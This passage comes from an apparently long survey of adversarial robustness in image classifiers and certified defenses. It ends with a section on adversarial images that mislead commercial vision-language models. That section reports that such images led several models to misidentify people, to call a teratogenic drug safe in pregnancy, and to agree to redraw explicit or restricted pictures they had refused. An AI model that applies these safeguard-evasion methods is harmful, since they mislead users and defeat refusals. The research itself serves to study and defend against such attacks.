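Amini and colleagues reason that these small variations carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. The flat region also has a gradient of zero, which they acknowledge masks the gradient. Thermometer encoding had failed because of similar flat steps, so MeanSparse needed to be tested against a strong adaptive attack.

The adaptive attack that Amini and colleagues designed raises the loss as PGD does, but pays a penalty for changing any value that the method would flatten. They ran it for 50 steps on a small network, a ResNet-18, and not on the network with the record. These are the accuracies they measured, with two widths for the flat region:

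| Version of the small network | Ordinary PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without MeanSparse | 51.56% | 51.56% |
| Flat within 0.20 standard deviations | 53.89% | 53.56% |
| Flat within 0.35 standard deviations | 55.50% | 55.26% |

The adaptive attack removed only a small part of the improvement. Amini and colleagues also tried Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and found a gain of about three points with the narrower flat region. But the adaptive attack's penalty only steers it away from the flat regions. BPDA, with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass, could have provided gradients for pushing values out of them. Another obvious test is to build examples on the nearly identical unmodified network and see whether they transfer. The researchers list neither test among their experiments.

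Croce and colleagues' tables contain lower figures for MeanSparse:

| Test | Original network | MeanSparse, as claimed | MeanSparse, as listed by Croce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

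In every row, the listed figure is slightly below the original network's accuracy. Croce and colleagues don't explain the difference, and Bunzel, who also takes data from RobustBench, still gives 75.28%. One would expect this pattern if a stronger attack had got around the masked gradients, but that is only an inference. Until someone explains the lower figures, 73.71% is the safer record. Even if 75.28% is right, the best network still fails on about a quarter of the images.

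### ImageNet

On ImageNet, the leaderboard uses a budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. The best entry in Croce and colleagues' table, a network called MIMIR, has 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. The runner-up's robust accuracy is 0.12 points lower, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 tested.

An adversarially trained network from 2019 had a robust accuracy of 29.2%. The best entries reached 38.1% in 2020, 47.6% in 2022 and almost 60% in 2023, roughly double the 2019 figure. Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet networks as trained without extra data, so most of this gain probably came from larger and newer network designs and better training.

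### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators, whose quality they measured by FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. The best generator scored 1.65 and the worst 35.54.

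They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, with N as the number of weights and D as the number of training images:

Loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The last term, E, remains however large they become. Better synthetic images lower E. For perfect ones, the researchers estimate A at 6.69, B at 9.89 and E at 0.48. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy:

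Accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × Loss

With an unlimited network and unlimited perfect images, only E remains, at 0.48, and the predicted accuracy plateaus at 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%. With images of the quality produced by the study's best generator, E is about 0.56 and the plateau falls to about 84%.

The formula fits the record network well. That network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. The three terms come to about 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which gives an accuracy of about 74%. Doubling both the network and the training set would take four times as much computation and shrink the first two terms by about 15%. By the same formula, that would raise accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points.

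Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance of about 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That would take 25,000 of the top AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. Their record network needed a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

The formulas were also useful at realistic scales, where they showed that Wang's team had used too large a network and too few images. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large and reached 71.6%, about one point higher than Wang's team. Another of their networks reached 71.7% without training on any real images.

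The 90% figure is much less certain than the prediction for nearby scales because it extends a curve from one family of networks on one dataset across nine powers of ten. A more complex version of the formula gives E as 0.52, which converts to about 87%. A new training method could also change the constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues argue that progress will depend on better methods and designs.

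### Images that people get wrong too

To find out why the predicted plateau is below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. The network got about 630 of these wrong even without an attack. Three of the researchers labeled the attacked versions and later the originals, and rated their confidence in each label as low or high. GPT-4 also labeled the attacked versions.

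The three people correctly labeled an average of about 64% of the attacked images, 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the originals. GPT-4 correctly labeled 44%. If people also correctly labeled the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labelers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the labelers chose the same wrong class as the network. Some of these showed clear features of a bird, a deer or a dog that were not in the original. The rest were too ambiguous to recognize.

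A change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what people see in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which is a problem for the usual definition of an adversarial example. The ℓ∞ norm limits how much each color value changes, not how different the picture looks afterwards. If an attack turns a horse into something that people see as a dog, the correct label in the benchmark is still "horse", and "dog" counts as an error. To score 100%, a network would therefore have to give some answers that people would consider wrong.

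A more sensible target would be human accuracy, or 100% of the valid images. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network is about 17 points behind people with or without those images, so they account for only part of its failures.

The human figure is a rough estimate, partly because all three people belonged to the research team. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% is not the accuracy people would have if someone could attack their vision directly. The set of invalid images would probably be different for another network. The close match between the human figure and the predicted plateau may therefore be partly a coincidence.

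Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after the ten-step training attack. The network is still trained to label it "horse." They suggest removing such images from training, but have only preliminary evidence of the problem.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying how an ordinary network would do. Bunzel made the comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. In this table, the last two columns show how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust networks lose on average:

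| Test | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary network | Loss against the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

These numbers come from Bunzel's tables, which some of the paper's figure captions contradict. The comparison with the best ordinary network overstates how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because that network usually also has a better design. The last column is fairer because it compares networks of matching design, although about half of its comparisons use a related design where nobody had published a result for the exact one. Among exact matches, the average loss ranges from 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget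 to 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

The most robust networks lose less clean accuracy than the average robust network. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the ten most robust are 5.85 points behind the best ordinary network. The loss has also shrunk over time. Among the RobustBench networks that share one common design, WideResNet-28-10, the ordinary version makes 522 mistakes on the 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, Carmon's robust version of 2019 makes 1,031, and Wang's of 2023 makes 756. Wang's team used synthetic images, so the better data improved both clean accuracy and robustness.

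Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover more clean accuracy. One such system, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Compared with Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it gains 1.5 points of clean accuracy and loses 4 points of robust accuracy.

### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of change up to one size. Amini and colleagues measured what happens beyond that size with a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. Before they added MeanSparse, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

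| Budget of the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 84.59% |
| 4/255 | 68.88% |
| 8/255 | 49.12% |
| 12/255 | 28.12% |
| 16/255 | 11.97% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the perturbations grow, with no sudden drop just above the largest size used in training. But at twice that size, the network is barely better than guessing among ten classes.

The same network was 60.0% accurate against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, which can alter a few color values by far more than 8/255. It had never trained on such changes, so some of its robustness does carry over. In Croce and colleagues' table, a network of about the same size that trained on ℓ2 changes was 67.7% accurate against them.

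Adversarial training has mixed results against natural disturbances such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labeled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones labeled 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. According to an explanation they cite, based on spatial frequency, adversarial training mainly makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, so the network relies more on broad differences between light and dark areas, which fog alters.

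Adversarial training improves average accuracy across many kinds of disturbance on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network is 73.5% accurate and Rebuffi's robust network is 82.8% accurate, although the robust network's extra training images may account for part of the difference. The best entry uses methods designed for such disturbances and reaches 92.8%. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network from 2020 is 36.1% accurate, slightly worse than a smaller ordinary network at 39.5%.

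## Defenses with mathematical proof

Adversarial training has held up under years of attack, but its measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. To avoid depending on attacks, some researchers built classifiers for which they could prove, image by image, that no change within the budget alters the answer.

### What a certificate guarantees

Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It applies to one classifier, one image, one norm and one radius, and it guarantees that the classifier assigns the same label to every image within that radius of the original. That label may still be wrong, so the usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius.

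Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness. Suppose a classifier has 60% certified accuracy and 75% robust accuracy under the strongest attack tried. For the 15% of images that make up the difference, that attack failed, but there is no proof of robustness, so a stronger attack might succeed.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method determines whether an adversarial example exists within the radius. By 2019 no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, which is fewer than the number of color values in a single ImageNet picture. A conservative method either proves that there is no adversarial example within the radius or gives no answer, and it may give no answer even when none exists. The methods below are all conservative.

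### Bounds carried through the layers

One way to get a certificate is to compute limits on the network's outputs that hold for all the permitted images at once. Each color value can vary only within a small range, which limits the range of each output of the first layer. Those ranges limit the outputs of the next layer, and so on up to the final scores.

Interval bound propagation does this with plain ranges. It stores each range as a center μ and a half-width r. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out, a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b turns these into

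μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The step after that, called a ReLU, usually sets negative values to zero, so the method applies it to both ends of each range. At the last layer, the method computes a lower bound on the correct class's score minus each other class's score. If all these bounds are above zero, no permitted change can alter the answer.

The ranges are often much too wide. Suppose a color value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and two neurons copy it. Each neuron's range has a center of 0.5 and a half-width of 0.1. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0. But the formula doesn't account for the two values always being equal, so it adds their half-widths and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the final ranges are too wide to prove anything.

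In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) used a tighter shape than interval bounds provide. ReLUs are difficult to bound when their input may be negative or positive. If the input lies between −1 and 3, interval bounds allow any output from 0 to 3, whatever the input is. The tighter method restricts each pair of input and output to a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). For an input of 1, the true output is 1, and the triangle allows only 1 to 1.5. Together, these triangles define a region that contains every possible output of the last layer.

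Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used a different bound, for networks with one hidden layer. They proved that no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can raise their network's error on MNIST above 35%.

Bounds like these work poorly on networks trained without them. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) proposed a tighter bound that gave meaningful guarantees for three such networks. The more common remedy is certified training, which uses the bounds to compute an upper limit on the worst-case loss and trains the network to minimize that limit, whereas adversarial training minimizes the highest loss that an attack finds. Certified training can lower the limit by making the network more robust or by finding weights for which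 the bounds are tight.

Because of this second effect, the crudest bounds turned out to train best. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, beat more sophisticated methods with plain intervals, a suitable loss and a careful training schedule, though they had to shrink the images for ImageNet. Interval bounds are still at the core of the leading methods of this kind, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

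The perturbations these proofs cover are still small. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares methods for training certified models on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. It leaves out the larger budget because Lipschitz networks clearly perform best there.

### Lipschitz networks

A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose a two-class network answers "cat" when its output f(x) is positive and "dog" when it is negative. If f(x) is 0.3 and K is 1, no change to the input smaller than 0.3 can make the output negative. In general, no change smaller than |f(x)|/K can alter the answer, and this bound is called the certified radius. With more than two classes, the margin replaces f(x), and K must limit how fast the margin can change. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep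 Learning* (2026) defines the margin as the predicted class's score minus the highest score among the others. Once K is known, computing the certified radius for an image takes a single run of the network.

It is hard to find a K small enough to be useful. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid K, but if each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a million times smaller than the margin. The network may be far less sensitive than this product suggests, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

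Designers get around this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing any distances. Every such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any stack of them. But ordinary training steps make the matrices no longer orthogonal, so earlier networks rebuilt them from other numbers throughout training. This was slow, and most of the networks had no more than 32 million weights.

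In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead update each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal. Because the rotations are small, a few terms of a series approximate them well, and a correction after each pass through the training data removes the accumulated error. They also had to replace convolution, the operation that image networks use to combine neighboring pixels. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture, with or without flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them. These changes let them train networks of up to 2 billion weights.

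### Randomized smoothing

Randomization, which Carlini and Wagner had singled out in 2017, led to proofs. Lecuyer and colleagues used it to build PixelDP, a certified defense that produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible guarantee for the noise they used.

Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, lets f label each copy, and returns the most common label:

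g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is highest

The noise η follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every color value. Let pA be the probability of the winning class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about −1.28 for p = 0.1. If σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

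The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. An attacker who moves the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all the base classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Its share of "cat" votes falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.5 leaves 61% of the votes for "cat", and a move of 0.64 leaves 50%, so "cat" no longer wins. Because this worst case is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

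The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies to networks far too large for bound propagation. It also does not require the noise to be unpredictable to the attacker. Attackers broke random resizing and padding by averaging over the randomness, but this theorem's guarantee already applies to the average.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

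1. They classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the likely winner.
2. They classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. From the count, they calculate a value that pA exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this value is above one half, they put it into the formula, with 1 minus this value for pB. Otherwise they abstain.

If the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat", the cautious value is about 0.897 and the radius about 0.632, slightly below the 0.641 that an exact pA of 0.9 would give. For each image, the method has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius.

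Hu and colleagues consider even this chance of error unacceptable for security-critical uses, and say that lowering it would take many more samples. That seems too pessimistic, since reducing it to one in a million in the same example would shrink the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy hardly depended on the confidence level.

The number of samples limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ. A larger radius requires stronger noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognize. In the ImageNet tests, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered clean accuracy from 67% to 44%.

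Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Labeling one without a certificate took 0.15 seconds and used only 100 copies of the picture, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain more often by changing pictures until the vote is nearly tied, and the certificate does not prevent this.

### How small these radii are

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This radius is not directly comparable to 8/255, or 0.031, which is an ℓ∞ budget that limits the change to each color value separately. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 color values alters each one by 0.5/√150,528, or 0.0013. That is about a third of one step out of 255, too little for an image file to record.

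The attacker may instead concentrate the change in fewer pixels. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. But an attacker who may change every value by 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, can make a total change with an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, twelve times the certified 0.5. CIFAR-10 pictures have fewer values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly comes to 2.3 steps per value.

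### Denoising before the vote

The base classifier has to recognize noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. In 2020, Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. This let them certify existing classifiers without retraining, but their certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at a radius of 0.5.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model and used a classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy. It reached 71.1% at the same radius, compared with a previous record of 57% for any method. DiffPure had used diffusion models for the same purpose, but without a proof and with many denoising steps. Carlini and colleagues estimated the clean picture in a single step. The result was blurry but mostly faithful, whereas the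 usual many-step process added sharp details that could belong to another class. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found a drawback to extra unguided steps, because each adds its own randomness.

The advantage disappears at large radii, where the noise is so strong that even a single step adds content that was not in the original picture. At a radius of 3, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 23.4% for a 2021 method that trains several networks together.

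### Certified accuracy by year

All radii in this table are in the ℓ2 norm, with color values from 0 to 1. Figures are comparable only between rows with the same test set and radius, and none is comparable with results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The Lipschitz literature uses radii such as 36/255 (0.14) and 108/255 (0.42).

| Test set and ℓ2 radius | Year | Method | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
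|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | 2021 | Cayley (Lipschitz) | 32.1% | 74.6% |
| | 2022 | AOL (Lipschitz) | 49.0% | 71.6% |
| | 2025 | BRO (Lipschitz), synthetic images | 54.5% | 87.2% |
| | 2026 | LipNeXt, synthetic images | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 2019 | PixelDP (smoothing) | 2.0% | 44.0% |
| | 2019 | Cohen (smoothing) | 43.0% | 75.0% |
| | 2019 | SmoothAdv (smoothing), extra images | 63.4% | 80.1% |
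| | 2022 | Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned classifier | 65.5% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, 0.14 | 2025 | BRONet (Lipschitz), synthetic images | 40.7% | 52.3% |
| | 2026 | LipNeXt | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 2019 | PixelDP (smoothing) | 16.0% | 33.0% |
| | 2019 | Cohen (smoothing) | 49.0% | 67.0% |
| | 2022 | Diffusion denoising | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 2019 | Cohen (smoothing) | 37.0% | 57.0% |
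| | 2022 | Diffusion denoising | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| | 2023 | LiResNet (Lipschitz) | 14.2% | 18.8% |
| | 2026 | LipNeXt | 22.4% | 41.0% |

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, most of the improvement in certified accuracy came during 2019, when SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, added adversarial training to smoothing. Three years later, the diffusion model raised certified accuracy by only two more points, though it raised clean accuracy by eleven.

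On ImageNet, LipNeXt beats the earlier Lipschitz network by eight points at a radius of 1. At 0.14, it is only half a point ahead of BRONet, which has far fewer weights but also trained on synthetic images. LipNeXt's best result at a radius of 1 is still less than half of what smoothing with a diffusion model achieved in 2022. That comparison somewhat favors smoothing, because its classifier had trained on a larger set of pictures and its guarantee holds only with high probability. LipNeXt did keep improving as it grew, and on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

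More recent work has tried to make smoothing faster. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They replace the thousands of noisy runs with samples from a formula that treats most of the network as linear around the image. Their confidence calculation therefore covers the sampling but not the error in the formula. That error could be large, because noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 28, and a network may be far from linear over that distance. They argue that their certificates are valid, but these depend on an approximation that Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not need.

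### Why certified accuracy is lower than robust accuracy

For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the robust and certified accuracies are measured in the same norm. The adversarially trained network that Amini and colleagues modified has 84.97% robust accuracy, about 19 points higher than the best certified accuracy in the table, 65.5%.

Some of this gap comes from the proofs. A conservative method fails to certify many safe images, as in the example of the two neurons whose difference is always zero. Smoothing has a similar weakness because its proof uses only the vote shares. Its guarantee must hold for the worst base classifier with those shares, and the real one is probably better.

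The rest of the gap arises because the two figures come from different networks, and a network that is easy to certify usually classifies less accurately. Wong and colleagues found that their method of certified training often drove many of a network's weights to zero. Lipschitz networks can't use most standard designs. Smoothed classifiers must recognize pictures under noise many times larger than the changes they protect against. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the noise is about 55 times as large as a change of 0.5.

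Measuring clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on the same network separates the two causes. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) does this for SortNet, a Lipschitz network for ℓ∞. A better proof or a better attack could still close the gap between SortNet's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy. The gap between its accuracy under attack and the adversarial-training record is the accuracy lost by choosing a network that is easy to certify.

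### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and may even harm it. Their main point is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest image with a different label, which is not necessarily the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A classifier can certify a wrong answer, including one an attacker caused. They give the example of a classifier that assigns every possible image the same label with 75% of the vote, so that every answer is certified even though the label gives the user no information about the image.

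*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes far larger than the certified radius but keeps the picture natural-looking. The classifier gives the altered picture a wrong label and a certificate with a large radius. The paper notes that this doesn't invalidate the certificates, because they never covered changes of that size.

The objection holds for single images but is weaker against certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers on labeled test images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that always gives the same answer would have a certified accuracy of 10%.

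Even for a single incoming image, a certificate is more informative than Cullen and colleagues suggest. Suppose the classifier certifies the image at a radius of 0.5, and an attacker can have moved it by at most 0.5. The original image then lies within the certified radius and must get the same label. The certificate therefore proves that no alteration within the attacker's limit changed the label, though it cannot show whether someone altered the image. If the label is wrong, the classifier would have mislabeled the original too. Wong and Kolter used this reasoning in 2017 to build a detector that flags every image without a certificate, which includes every adversarial example within the limit and some harmless images. Cullen and colleagues come close to the same view when they call a missing certificate the only reliable information that a user can act on.

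Such a detector is only practical if it rarely flags harmless images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, built detectors for ordinary classifiers by estimating a Lipschitz constant near each image. On a CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every attack tried within the budget, with formal certificates for 62% to 82% of those attacks. But at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one of the detectors also rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, still far too many for most uses. On ImageNet, the researchers reduced false alarms to 3.6%, but with a budget of only 0.1, which is less than a tenth of a step per color value if spread evenly.

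Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by showing them where not to search. This matters mainly if the system publishes its certificates, since a white-box attacker can compute them anyway. Knowing a certificate may speed up a search outside the certified radius, but it can't make an attack inside that radius succeed.

Their objection about norms is harder to answer. A certificate in one norm gives much weaker protection in another, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet guarantees nothing against an attacker who may change every color value by a single step. Rotating or shifting a picture can move it a large distance in any of these norms, though a person still sees the same object. Cullen and colleagues add that certified radii are often too small to rule out changes that nobody would notice. A certificate does guarantee robustness under one precisely stated threat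 model, as it is meant to, but the threat models covered so far are narrower than those used to test adversarial training.

The proofs also assume ideal arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that an attacker can exploit the rounding to violate a guarantee in real software. The paper proposes calculating with ranges wide enough to contain the rounding errors, and demonstrates this repair for linear models and exact methods.

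Cullen and colleagues fear that users will hear "guaranteed" and neglect other precautions, so that certificates provide "security theater". They respond to the argument that partial protection is better than none by saying that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. They support this prediction with a comparison to privacy guarantees, not with cases of users who were misled. There may be few such cases yet. In 2022, the researchers behind the rounding attacks knew of no certified defense in use, and three years later Cullen and colleagues still described the field's projects as far from ready for deployment.

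## The same flaw in models that read both images and text

Vision-language models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok accept any question about a picture and answer in sentences, whereas an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a language model uses those numbers and the user's question to write an answer. Many open models use a public encoder called CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions to give a picture and a fitting caption similar embeddings. The encoder is a neural network, like an image classifier, and attackers can fool it in the same way.

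### False answers from commercial models

In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, reported tests on six models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. They built the altered images entirely on public CLIP encoders, with methods about ten years old, and did not use the weights of the models they were attacking. Each image still looked much like the original to a person, but its embedding resembled that of a different picture or phrase. The images transferred to all six models, though not equally well. These are the larger tests, some of which used related image-generating models:

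| Altered images | What the models did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of eight historical events, altered to match the phrase "fake news" | Called the event fake | 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
| 90 portraits of celebrities, each altered to match another celebrity | Named the celebrity the attacker had chosen | 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2) |
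| The same 90 portraits | Failed to name the real person | 84.4% to 95.6% |
| 100 versions of ten explicit pictures | Agreed to redraw the picture, after refusing every original | 70% to 100%, across three image generators |
| 100 portraits of public figures | Agreed to make a new picture of the person, after refusing every original | 86% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |

The portrait tests leave out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which decline to identify people in pictures.

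The researchers altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to match a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models then said in every trial that it was safe to take during pregnancy, and only Gemini recognized the drug. Grok said that a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms in the world, was safe to eat. All the models had recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one, but switched to the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its picture to match a Rolex.

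The historical photographs are the weakest evidence in the table, because a model that calls an altered photograph fake may have simply detected the alteration. In a separate test with a portrait, models could identify the manipulated version by its visible noise. The table has no control, such as the same photographs altered to match a neutral phrase, so nobody can tell how much the words "fake news" contributed. (According to the paper, every model except Claude was fooled most of the time, but its figure for Qwen is 47.5%.) The portraits and watches are stronger evidence, because noise alone would not make a model name a particular celebrity or prefer a cheap watch.

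The changes were also larger than those that fool a classifier whose weights the attacker knows. Most tests allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, and at 4/255 the models almost never named the chosen celebrity. Pictures of medicine packets needed 32/255, because the models can read the name on the box. Zhang and colleagues admit that an attentive user could notice some of the alterations. When they started from random noise and altered it to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a recognizable smoking figure and fragments of the words. They conclude that the alterations work by conveying concepts, which any model with a similar encoder will respond to. Bartoldson and colleagues had already found that some attacks on small pictures change what people see in them.

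Here the attacker has a reason to keep the change small, which Goodfellow, in his objection to the toy problem, said real attackers lack. Someone who asks Grok about a picture on the social network X sees both the picture and the reply, and will only believe the reply if the picture looks ordinary. Safety training helps little, because it teaches a model which requests to refuse, and these answers would be harmless if the picture showed what the model took it to show. Longer answers can give the attack away. For example, Grok recommended a worn-out, brandless pair of shoes for their "Air Jordan styling", which might make a buyer suspicious.

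### Stronger attacks and signs of improvement

Four months later, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, reported a similar but stronger attack. It succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten leading commercial models, with rates of 77.2% against GPT-5.4 and 81.6% against Claude 4.6. Two earlier attacks built on the same public encoders averaged 36.2% and 44.0%. Anyone who had tested these models with only the older attacks would have greatly overestimated their robustness, as designers of classifier defenses repeatedly did with their defenses. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them and sometimes made the errors worse. In October 2026, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* added examples from newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These examples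 were selected, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that attacks succeed much more often on some open models than on others. One model, Phi-3.5-Vision, gave the attacker's chosen answer only about 2% of the time. The paper describes it as highly robust and suggests studying its design. But the rate stayed near 2% no matter how large a change the attacker could make, and Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign of a faulty test. Until someone designs an attack for this model, the low rate is at least as likely to come from a weak attack as from a robust model.

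A comparison of two generations from one company is more encouraging. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered pictures together with their captions and asked models whether the two matched. One of its attacks succeeded against this many pairs:

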